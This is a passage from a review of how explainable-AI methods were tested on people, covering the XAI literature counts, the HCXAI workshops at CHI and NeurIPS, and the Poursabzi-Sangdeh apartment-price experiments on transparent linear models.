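The practitioners often described interpretability as something people do together. For example, a model builder and a domain expert compare how they expect the model to behave with how it seems to behave, then revise their expectations or the model. They often aimed to build trust between people in the organization as well as trust in the model. At the bank, a data scientist might show the head of lending a SHAP chart mainly to demonstrate that her team has done its job properly. An experiment in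 which a lone crowdworker reads a chart and guesses an output would not measure this use.

Both samples are small, as is normal for interviews, so neither can show how common a need is. Both also consist of professionals, so the views of people such as loan applicants appear only through designers who have studied them.

### European law and DARPA

Researchers also had reasons from outside the field to be interested in users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies that make certain important decisions about people entirely by machine to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Abdul and colleagues wrote that the law includes a "right to explanation". Lawyers dispute this, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding.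 Rong and colleagues found that papers with user studies frequently cite the GDPR because of this debate, and credit the debate with much of the shift toward explainability.

The law probably did more to promote explanations than to promote testing them. It helped counterfactual methods in particular, because Wachter and colleagues had argued that counterfactual explanations would comply with the GDPR. Keane and colleagues reply that this argument assumes people can understand such explanations, which nobody had adequately shown. The objection is fair, because whether information is meaningful depends on who receives it, and a company can produce a counterfactual for every rejected applicant without asking any of them how they understood it.

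The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, pushed for testing more directly by requiring evaluation with users in its XAI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Less than a year into the program, Abdul and colleagues credited it with driving the surge of interest in explainable AI. DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a separate team to study the psychology of explanation.

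In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), David Gunning, who started the program, and three colleagues report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Improving users' performance was harder, because explanations helped only when the task was difficult enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. They concluded that there was no universal solution. Because they had managed or evaluated the program themselves, their mixed verdict on performance is more convincing than a favorable one would have been.

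### How many papers tested explanations on people

Three reviews allow an estimate of how far the turn to users went. Keane and colleagues examined 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, covering 100 distinct methods. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, took papers from twelve large conferences on AI, machine learning and related subjects. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months with a librarian designing a search of Scopus, a database of research in all fields. Their results look incompatible:

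| Review | Papers in the denominator | Share that involved people |
|---|---|---|
| Keane and colleagues | 117 papers on counterfactual explanations | 31% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing an explanation method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

Most of the difference comes from how the reviewers searched. Suh and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", which left 253 papers. They read those, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people. They counted every other paper as untested. The search words did not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that says "we ran a user study" and uses none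 of the other phrases. It would also miss a paper that mentions its user test only in the main text.

The other reviews suggest that it missed a great many papers. Nauta and colleagues' 22 percent is about 69 papers, from only twelve conferences, not including CHI, IUI or FAccT. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers with user studies in five years of nine conferences, four of which Nauta and colleagues also covered. A full search of a decade's literature should find far more than 128.

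The denominator is also very broad. If a hospital team uses SHAP to explain its predictions of kidney failure and mentions explainable AI in the abstract, its paper is probably one of the 18,254, even though it offers no new explanation method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user test, but they assume that such papers are a small minority. They add that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7 percent. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that most papers on explainable AI include no user test, but not of "fewer than 1%", which is best read as a lower bound.

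About a fifth is a better estimate for papers that propose a method. Keane and colleagues' 31 percent includes experiments on counterfactual explanations in general, often with examples that no algorithm had produced. Only 25 papers, or 21 percent, tested their specific method, very close to Nauta and colleagues' figure. Only seven compared one method with another.

Older counts that are often quoted alongside these measure something else. The claim that 5 percent of papers evaluate their explanations usually comes from a 2018 survey by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada. According to Nauta and colleagues, that figure covers any evaluation that quantified the method's relevance. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed explanations in systems that give advice, using papers they collected in 2016. Nauta and colleagues cite their finding that 21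 percent of 190 techniques and tools had any evaluation beyond toy examples, which is similar to the later shares for user studies only by coincidence.

Developers cannot settle how many features a counterfactual explanation should change without user tests. According to Keane and colleagues, they generally agree that a good explanation changes few features, but most do not commit to a number, and the few who do give numbers ranging from one or two to as many as 30. When a group at the University of Ulm varied the number, people rated explanations that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed one. These ratings suggest that people do not always prefer the shortest explanation, but they do not show that the longer explanations led to better understanding.

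Many of the tests researchers did run were weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having a human evaluation, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or on students standing in for pilots and doctors. Some researchers only asked whether participants found the output explainable, or compared their method with an obviously bad alternative. In Nauta and colleagues' set, 23 percent of the user studies involved domain experts, so only about one method paper in twenty had what Doshi-Velez and Kim call an application-grounded evaluation.

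Researchers have some good reasons to skip user tests. Nauta and colleagues list several, including the bias toward simple explanations that Herman warned about and the fact that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Suh and colleagues compare explanation methods to drugs, which no company would sell after testing them only on mice. This comparison applies when a paper claims that its explanations help people, but a paper that claims only to describe a model accurately needs a test of faithfulness instead.

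At the twelve conferences Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share of method papers with a user study stayed at around 20 percent from 2016 to 2020. Over the same period, the share that offered only hand-picked examples fell and the share with some quantitative test rose slightly. Among papers on counterfactuals, the share with user studies fell as the number of new methods grew rapidly. So the people who invented explanation methods did not, on the whole, become more likely to test them on users. The number of user studies grew because the field grew and because other researchers, many of them in HCI, tested existing methods on users.

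## The human-centered workshops at CHI and NeurIPS, 2021–2022

CHI hosted the first workshop on human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) in May 2021. HCXAI starts with who needs an explanation, why and where, rather than with the algorithm. In December, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on human-centered AI, with explanation as one of many themes. The organizers of both workshops wanted more attention to users, but that did not necessarily mean more experiments. At NeurIPS in 2022, papers that argued for a position or proposed a framework outnumbered experiments on people by about six to one.

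### The ideas behind HCXAI

Upol Ehsan, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, was the lead organizer at CHI. In his essay *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI: the journey so far*, he describes how he came to think that better algorithms would not be enough.

Ehsan began with the technical problem of making an AI agent give reasons for its actions in plain English. He, Mark Riedl and others trained a neural network on explanations that people had given, so that it could produce a "rationale" for each of the agent's actions as if a person had taken it. One agent played Frogger, a computer game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road, so a rationale might be that the frog was waiting for a gap in the traffic. The team first scored the rationales automatically, then ran two user studies to test whether people found them plausible.

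Ehsan reports that the rationales did well in both studies, but a plausible rationale is not necessarily faithful. A network that has learned how people talk about Frogger can give a sensible reason that played no part in the agent's choice, and neither the automatic score nor the users' opinions would reveal this.

A technology company then hired Ehsan to improve a cybersecurity tool. The tool helped analysts find firewall ports that people had opened and forgotten to close, which can let attackers in. It was accurate and gave technical explanations for its recommendations, but the analysts hardly used it. The team's director assumed the tool needed a better model or better-written explanations.

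Ehsan interviewed and surveyed the people involved and studied how they worked. He concluded that the analysts' main objection was about blame. If they followed a bad recommendation, they would suffer the consequences, while nobody could fire the AI. They also had no legitimate way to contest the AI's recommendations, so they ignored them. They wanted to see which colleagues had dealt with similar recommendations, what those colleagues had done, and when and why. Ehsan calls this information social transparency. At a bank, for example, a loan officer might see the model's score for an applicant along with a note that a colleague overruled a similar score last month, and why.

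According to Ehsan, use of the firewall tool rose sharply once it included a version of social transparency. The case is good evidence that an explanation can fail for reasons unrelated to its content, but weaker evidence that social transparency solves the problem, because Ehsan gives no usage figures and describes no comparison group. Increased use also doesn't show that analysts made better decisions, since an analyst who sees that respected colleagues accepted a recommendation might accept a wrong one more readily.

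Two papers present these ideas in general form. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl proposed what they called a reflective sociotechnical approach. They borrowed the AI researcher Phil Agre's idea of critical technical practice, in which people who build a technology also keep questioning the assumptions behind it. They questioned the assumption that opening the black box would solve the problem of explanation. They recommended that designers ask what this view leaves out, then work with users to address it, for example in joint design sessions. At CHI 2021, Ehsan and Riedl introduced social transparency in *Expanding Explainability*, a paper they wrote with Vera Liao, Michael Muller and Justin Weisz. Liao also helped organize HCXAI, and Muller helped organize the workshops at NeurIPS.

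### Who, why and where

In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2021) made the case for the first workshop. The eight organizers included Liao, Riedl, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, a psychologist who studies robots, and researchers on automated driving. They repeated Miller's complaint that machine-learning researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and proposed three questions to ask instead.

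The organizers first asked who the explanation is for. An engineer working on a self-driving car needs different information from a passenger, and people with different backgrounds can interpret the same explanation differently. The organizers also asked why people want an explanation. They drew on interviews by Liao and her colleagues, who found that users may want insight for a decision, a sense of what the AI can do, help in adapting how they use it, or a way to improve it. Finally, they asked where people will use the explanation. They wrote that skepticism toward the AI may matter more than trust in settings where mistakes are dangerous, and suggested learning from research on aviation and driving, where excessive trust in automation has long been a concern.

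Ehsan and colleagues also wanted researchers to evaluate explanations with the intended users in the intended setting, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. They did not reject other measures, and cited a review of 69 papers that covers five kinds, ranging from people's understanding of the AI to computational checks of whether an explanation correctly describes what the model has learned.

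The proposal also relies on a sociological theory, the social construction of technology, which holds that different groups attach different meanings to a new technology and that its final form depends partly on which meaning prevails. For the bank's data scientist, an explainable model may be one she can debug. A regulator may want the bank to be able to justify its decisions, and an applicant may want to know what to do next. In this theory, the range of meanings is called interpretive flexibility, and the point at which the groups settle on one is called closure. Ehsan and colleagues thought that explainable AI was far from closure and did not want to force it. In a NeurIPS 2022 poster, Ehsan and Riedl later argued that a single definition was neither feasible nor desirable at that stage and could stifle innovation.

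The theory reasonably describes a field in which, as Preece and colleagues had already observed, several communities used the same word for different things. But keeping the meaning open makes it harder to show that an explanation has failed. If a feature-attribution chart doesn't help loan officers catch errors, its designer can reply that it was meant for someone else or for another purpose. The organizers seem to have recognized a version of this problem, since they wanted evaluation methods that transfer from one setting to another and asked about the pitfalls of standard metrics. Researchers can learn less from one study about the next system when the measure depends heavily on who uses the explanation, why and where.

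*HCXAI2021* (2021), the call for papers on EasyChair, lists nine guiding questions about users, their goals, areas of application, evaluation and future research, including one on what explainable AI would require in the Global South. None is about getting more accurate information out of a model. The organizers asked for papers of up to four pages that took "a well-justified position", and they welcomed study results, literature reviews, reports from industry and work in progress.

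Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, their proposal for a second workshop, that more than 100 people from over 14 countries attended the first. They had expected about 30 participants and set a maximum of 40, but the pandemic moved the workshop online. They received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24, which is more than WHI accepted in 2018. The submissions are better evidence of interest than the turnout, which the organizers had a reason to emphasize, because writing a paper takes more effort than attending an online workshop. Miller gave the keynote, and the paper sessions dealt with involving users, designing explanations and theoretical frameworks.

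### Explanations that mislead

For the second workshop, in 2022, Ehsan and colleagues added harms that participants in the first had raised. One was that an organization might use explanations against people, for example to make them trust an AI more than they should. Another was the dark pattern, a design that steers users toward choices that benefit the designer at their expense. For example, a bank might show rejected applicants only the reasons that reflect badly on them, so that fewer complain.

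The organizers noted that not all harm is intentional. A well-meant explanation can trigger a cognitive bias and lead people to over-trust the system. At NeurIPS a few months earlier, Ehsan and Riedl had presented a paper on such "explainability pitfalls". Rules against deception would not stop a designer who sincerely believes that a misleading chart helps.

The new questions also covered "ethics washing", in which a company claims to care about ethics without changing what it does. Others concerned incentives that lead organizations to put growth and AI adoption above everything else, and who holds power over explanations. The organizers added a fourth basic question, when to explain. Most systems show an explanation with the output or soon after it, but a busy doctor may have no time to study one during the working day and may learn more by reviewing it later. The organizers cited research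 in which doctors' willingness to consider a model's output varied with stress and fatigue.

Experiments can address some of these concerns. For example, a researcher can measure unintended over-trust by checking whether people accept wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation. Ethics washing and incentives need interviews or fieldwork instead, because the evidence is in what organizations do over months or years. The 2022 agenda was therefore broader than the case for user studies.

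Misleading explanations also raise the problem of faithfulness again. To show that the bank's stated reasons are selective, an investigator has to compare them with what the model computes. None of the 13 guiding questions for 2022 covers how to do this. The organizers described, apparently with approval, a growing area of research on post-hoc explanations that make a decision accessible to users rather than describing exactly how the model works.

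The second workshop was again online and drew a similar crowd. The organizers counted over 220 participants and 110 submissions across the first two years. The guest speaker in 2022 was Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation. The paper sessions covered concerns about explanations, trust and cooperation, and how to tailor explanations to individuals.

### Human-centered AI at NeurIPS

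The first NeurIPS workshop on the subject met online on December 13, 2021. Its website, *Human Centered AI* (2021), describes the goal as AI that increases human abilities and leaves people in control. The eight organizers included Muller, of IBM Research, and Adrian Weller, who had helped run WHI since 2017. Cynthia Rudin, a WHI speaker in 2018, was one of the four invited speakers. The other three worked on human-centered data science, misinformation and interactive tools for creative professionals.

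The organizers listed 15 themes, from privacy and fairness to qualitative research. Under transparency and explainability, they asked which kinds are helpful "to whom in concrete settings", much as Tomsett and colleagues had at WHI three years earlier. Judging by their titles, about six of the 40 accepted papers deal mainly with explanation. One, on how types of explanation affect laypeople's trust in AI symptom checkers, is probably an experiment. Another explores what Netflix users want explained, and a third is a case study of an AI system already in use. The other three seem to be mainly arguments, including one that advises designers to "Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations".

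The second workshop took place online on December 9, 2022. Weller was no longer an organizer, but Liao and Hal Daumé III, both of whom had organized that year's HCXAI, had joined. The call from NeurIPS (2022) keeps the 15 themes and asks for position papers of one or two pages. The program, also from NeurIPS (2022), has six keynotes, 32 posters and eight panels of three short talks. The panels covered a wide range of subjects:

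| Panel | One of its papers |
|---|---|
| Explainable AI | What 20 users of a real application want explained |
| Large models | How non-experts write prompts for a chatbot |
| Creativity and collaboration | Why AI design tools need explanations |
| Values and participation | Involving young people in the design of AI |
| Social good and wellbeing | Stateless people in Danish asylum data |
| Users | Making bail decisions more consistent |
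| Critical | A chatbot for women who run small businesses |
| Data work | How to write instructions for labeling medical images |

A second paper in the creativity panel was about explainability, bringing the total to five of the 24 panel papers. A few contributions elsewhere in the program dealt with safety or value alignment.

The abstracts in NeurIPS's *Program* describe three studies from the explanation panel. Sunnie Kim and her co-authors interviewed 20 users of an AI application and found that the users' knowledge of AI and of the subject matter shaped what they wanted from an explanation. They concluded that users should help design explanations. In another interview study, doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers were often dissatisfied with one-off explanations such as lists of important features. They strongly preferred interactive explanations and agreed that a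 conversation in ordinary language would suit them. The third study compared the themes in people's explanations of why a text was sexist with the themes in an AI's explanations.

This preference fits Miller's view of explanation as part of a conversation. But these interviews can't show that doctors would make better decisions if they could question a model. A conversation might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

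### What the papers contained

The table sorts the 56 papers and posters from 2022 by the main kind of evidence in their abstracts, and most are arguments. The table also shows the ten that deal mainly with explanation and compares them with a technical workshop on explainable AI at NeurIPS 2021. The figures for that workshop are based only on titles.

| Main contribution | Human-centered AI, 2022 | Of these, on explanation | Explainable AI for debugging, 2021 |
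|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on people | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interviews, observation or a pilot study | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Position, framework or theory | 31 | 6 | 0 |
| New method, tool or dataset | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Analysis of existing models, methods, texts or data | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 10 | 20 |

Some papers could go in more than one row. Kim and her co-authors, for example, call theirs a position paper, but the table counts it under interviews. One poster has no abstract and is counted as a position because of its title. Moving a few papers would not change the main result that none of the ten papers on explanation reports an experiment on whether an explanation helped anyone. This is largely because of the workshop's format, since a two-page position paper has little room for an experiment and researchers who had run one could send it to CHI as a full paper. The table therefore shows what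 people discussed at the workshop and can't measure how much user testing the field was doing.

The five experiments examined other ways to support human judgment. In one, 30 participants worked with code that an AI had suggested. Some highlights marked code to which the model had assigned a low probability, and others marked code that a second model predicted people would edit. With the predicted edits highlighted, participants finished significantly faster and made more localized changes, and they strongly preferred this version. Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who had studied stated accuracy with Yin and Wallach, were co-authors. The result suggests that showing people where to look can help even without explaining why the model made a mistake, although 30 people is a small sample.

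A much larger experiment tested instructions for labeling medical images, using 14,040 images labeled by 156 professional annotators and 708 crowdworkers. Adding example pictures to the instructions improved the labels significantly, but adding only more text did not. The study was not about explaining a model, but its results are a reason not to assume that more information helps.

A poster by Neil Natarajan and three co-authors addressed faithfulness more directly than the HCXAI calls had. They pointed out that an automated explanation is the output of an algorithm, so people should trust it only with good reason. They proposed that developers state the uses for which an explanation can and cannot be trusted. This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion of identifying the tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough. Both proposals are difficult to carry out because the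 developer first needs a way to test faithfulness.

### Explanations for developers

The technical workshop in the table met on December 14, 2021, the day after the human-centered one. According to its website, XAI4Debugging (2021), the organizers deliberately narrowed explainable AI to developers and researchers who already know their models well but need to find and fix problems in them. They therefore answered HCXAI's question about who the explanation is for by choosing the group that Tomsett and colleagues call creators, for whom information about a model's inner workings is most clearly useful.

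At least four of the 20 paper titles reflect this choice, as they concern what happens inside a network. One paper is about interpreting and controlling the language model BERT through individual neurons, the small units that together produce its output. Another is about debugging the internals of convolutional networks, a common type of image model. A third follows the flow of information inside vision transformers, a newer type, and a fourth explores the internal representation of a system that generates music. Jacob Andreas gave an invited talk on describing a network's internal features in ordinary language.

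Half of the papers presented a new method or model, but the workshop also included criticism of existing methods. In his invited talk, Julius Adebayo argued that it is hard to use post-hoc explanations to detect when a model relies on a misleading cue, such as the snow in the wolf pictures. Ribeiro, who had introduced LIME, co-authored a paper on whether feature-attribution methods identify the right features.

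The organizers invited user studies with developers, but none is evident from the paper titles. The closest is "Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation", whose title suggests simulated users rather than people. Other papers may still include a small test. The workshop nevertheless seems to have had the opposite weakness from the human-centered one. Its researchers had a specific user in mind and examined models closely, but they offered little evidence that their results helped developers fix more problems.

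Technical and human-centered meetings were not completely separate. The program committee for the debugging workshop included HCI researchers such as Yunfeng Zhang of IBM, and Alice Xiang, a WHI organizer in 2020, introduced one of the speakers. That summer, the *ICML 2021 Workshop on Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021) accepted two papers by Felix Biessmann related to human evaluation. Judging by its title, one found that scores computed without people do not correlate with measures that involve people. If that holds generally, researchers can't substitute the computed scores for testing explanations on people.

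### HCXAI and large language models

The third HCXAI workshop, held at CHI in 2023, focused more on the stages of building and using an AI system, and included a debate between Miller, Lombrozo and the philosopher Andrés Páez. By then, the series had attracted more than 350 participants. The organizers considered turning the series into a conference, as the organizers of FAT* had done with their workshops.

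For the fourth workshop, the organizers asked in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024) whether opening the black box was still realistic for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their reasons for doubt included that these models have hundreds of billions of parameters that act together, and that many companies don't let outsiders inspect them. Even with full access, most people could not understand the raw numbers unless someone turned them into a picture or a summary. The organizers mentioned OpenAI's work on the patterns that activate individual neurons and asked how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help anyone use ChatGPT better, especially people who are not AI experts.

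They argued that much of what matters lies outside the black box, because that is where the people are, but they did not conclude that explainable AI was doomed. The firewall case supports their argument, since the analysts could not have learned from the model's neurons who would take the blame for a mistake.

The neuron example is persuasive as an argument about ordinary users but weaker as one about explainable AI as a whole, because the same proposal counts data scientists and regulators among the people who need explanations. By HCXAI's own reasoning, the value of opening the black box should depend on who opens it. A developer, for example, might use a neuron's function to find a fault, which would benefit users who never hear about the neuron.

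The organizers also asked whether a language model that can answer "why" questions is really explaining itself. As with the Frogger rationales, answering this requires evidence about how the model reached its output, which researchers can get by changing the input and observing how the output changes, or by examining the model's internals.

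## The apartment-price experiments on transparent models

The HCXAI organizers doubted that opening the black box of a large language model would help most of its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and three Microsoft colleagues had already tested a much easier case, a model that is a short sum and can be opened by showing people its numbers. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version presented at CHI in 2021), reports four experiments with 3,800 crowdworkers in total. People who saw the simplest open model were the best at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. In three of the four experiments, seeing a model's numbers also made people worse at correcting a large mistake it made.

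The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction, and it shows that some results surprised them.

### Same predictions, different presentation

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. They saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum like the ones FICO used for credit scores.

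The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some participants saw a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, and others saw one that used all eight features. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients (the weights in the sum) and half saw the model as a black box. A fifth group had no model, so the researchers could measure whether having one helped. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group.

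Two models would normally predict different prices, so people might follow one more closely just because its prices looked more sensible. To prevent this, the researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and fitted only the other six coefficients of the larger model. They rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments on which the rounded predictions agreed. Since everyone with a model saw the same prices for these apartments, any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Yin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, used a similar method in their speed-dating experiments.

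Participants first practiced on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. They then went through twelve new apartments without learning the prices. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate.

### How the researchers scored an answer

The instructions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants contain the whole two-feature model:

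$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million, and the apartment really sold for $925,000. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $800,000, then sees the $1.0 million and estimates $900,000 herself. Her scores would be:

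| Measure | Formula | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $\lvert m - u_m \rvert$, the model's prediction minus her guess of it | $200,000 |
| Deviation | $\lvert m - u_a \rvert$, the model's prediction minus her own estimate | $100,000 |
| Prediction error | $\lvert a - u_a \rvert$, the actual price minus her own estimate | $25,000 |

The researchers counted a small deviation as good on ordinary apartments, because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments were unusual, and for these a large deviation was good. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gives $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price, but they were confident that the prediction was far too high. The other was a real apartment with one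 bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000.

A participant could correct the model in this sense without knowing why it was wrong. The unusual apartments always came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### Easier to predict but harder to correct

These are the averages that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

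| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

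As the researchers had predicted, the two-feature model with visible coefficients was by far the easiest to simulate. But visible coefficients helped only when there were few of them, and people who saw all eight were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none.

The researchers had also predicted that people would follow the open two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference, and the $4,000 gap was in the wrong direction. The test statistic implies a margin of error of very roughly $12,000, which is small compared with the average apartment price of $1.2 million, so the experiment was large enough for this null result to be informative.

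Having a model reduced people's errors by about $100,000, no matter how the researchers presented it. People would have done even better by copying its predictions. Based on the prices in the paper's appendix, the rounded predictions were off by only about $165,000 on average.

The most surprising result came from the three-bathroom apartment, which the model overpriced. People who saw the open two-feature model valued it at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price, while the averages for the other three groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Across both model sizes, people who saw coefficients stayed significantly closer to the inflated price. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, though they had not preregistered a direction for this effect. A general tendency to defer to open models can't explain the result, because on ordinary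 apartments the people who saw coefficients had departed from the model slightly more than the black-box groups did.

Results for the real two-bathroom apartment were less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's, but people who saw coefficients gave estimates further from the true price. People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

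New York prices may have been too unfamiliar to most Americans for participants to judge them. For the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones and recruited 750 new people. The average simulation error was $12,000 for the open two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. The open model again did not reduce deviation, which was $14,000 to $16,000 in every group. The open two-feature group valued the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $146,000, against a model price of $150,000, and the other groups' averages were between $122,000 and $136,000.

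### Testing for information overload

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, began as a check on the finding that people did not follow the open model more closely. A small deviation can mean that the model changed someone's mind or that she agreed with it already. The researchers therefore switched to weight of advice, a measure from research on how people take advice:

$$\frac{\lvert u_a^{(2)} - u_a^{(1)} \rvert}{\lvert m - u_a^{(1)} \rvert}$$

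Here $u_a^{(1)}$ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and $u_a^{(2)}$ is the estimate afterward. Someone who raises her estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1.0 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

In a pilot, people estimated a price, saw the model, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Those with the transparent two-feature model soon made first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the rule about bathrooms and square feet. This could be a benefit of a simple transparent model, but it meant that first estimates no longer measured what people thought independently of the model. In the full experiment, participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model.

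The planned comparison again found no significant difference in how closely people followed the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labeling the black box "Human Expert" did not change how closely people followed it either. However, the appendix reports that people who saw coefficients followed the model more closely overall than people who did not (p = 0.001). Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both groups that saw coefficients and 0.55 in the two-feature black-box group. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients had followed the model slightly less closely. The evidence therefore shows no consistent effect of openness on following, but it does not firmly establish that there is none.

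In the third experiment, visible coefficients no longer did harm, and people who saw them corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment as well as everyone else did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. One was information overload, in which a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each apartment without a model on the screen. The other was anchoring, in which a visible number pulls a person's judgment toward it. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's output while they estimated the price. Someone who could simulate the model well would have seen a number that was much too high. Black-box users wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a more helpful anchor.

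The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this explanation using only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's output. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. This experiment used two such apartments, the earlier one and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

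The next table compares the harm from visible coefficients on the 726-square-foot apartment across the experiments. The effect sizes show how much closer people who saw coefficients stayed to the inflated price than those who did not. They are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely participants' answers varied, and are approximate because they were calculated from the reported test statistics.

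| Experiment | What else was on the screen | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | Their guess of the model's output | 0.2 |
| 2. Typical American prices | Their guess of the model's output | 0.3 |
| 3. Weight of advice | Their own earlier estimate | 0.0 |
| 4. Without a warning | No earlier guess or estimate | 0.4 |
| 4. With a warning | The warning | 0.0 |

Showing the model's coefficients still did harm when people had not guessed the model's output, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The warning led people to correct the model more, by about a third of a standard deviation. It also removed the harm from visible coefficients for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the smaller apartment, the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but it was still nearly half as large as without the warning.

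Information overload fits these results, but the test is indirect, because a warning that names the problem might help whatever the reason people had missed it. They may have missed it for a reason other than overload. For example, seeing that each bathroom "is worth" $350,000 may have made a high price for three bathrooms seem justified. Overload also suggests that eight visible coefficients should do more harm than two, yet in the first two experiments the two-feature group stayed closest to the inflated price. Anchoring could account for that, since this group simulated the model best, but the researchers could not check this in the fourth experiment because it did not include the eight-feature model. They say only that the harm was "seemingly" due to overload, and they did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

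"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" suggests automatically warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimates before showing the model's, and hiding the model's internals until users ask for them. The fourth experiment supports the warning. The third experiment's results are encouraging for asking first, but it was not designed to test this. None of the four experiments tested hiding the internals until requested.

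### How far the results extend

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only laypeople, linear regression and apartment prices, in short sessions. Details of the models may also have affected the results. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which makes statistical sense but may have looked like an error to participants. People with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, and nobody told them that using those features would barely improve its accuracy.

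The researchers left out deep neural networks because a network would have differed from a small linear model in accuracy and number of features as well as in presentation. They argue that their black-box conditions are still informative about networks, since participants had no reason to think the hidden model was simple. That argument is reasonable for the black-box conditions, but the experiments can't show how people respond to a post-hoc explanation of a network, because the coefficients participants saw were the model itself and therefore perfectly faithful.

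Participants received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, so a bad estimate cost them nothing. A home buyer might study the three-bathroom apartment more carefully. The small bonus in Yin and colleagues' experiment made no detectable difference, but ten cents is far less than a buyer risks by overpaying for a home. According to *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a general critique of such experiments, researchers can't know how well an experimental setting stands in for the real task, but they should at least be clear about the setting so that their conclusions about the experiment itself are valid. The apartment study does well by that standard, but its dollar figures should not be taken as estimates of what would happen at a real estate agency.

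The result about mistakes also comes from testing only one kind. In every case, the model overpriced an apartment with too many bathrooms, and people could spot the problem by looking at the apartment. Visible coefficients might help more when the fault is in the model's rule, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, but these experiments did not test that.

### Interpretability as something people do

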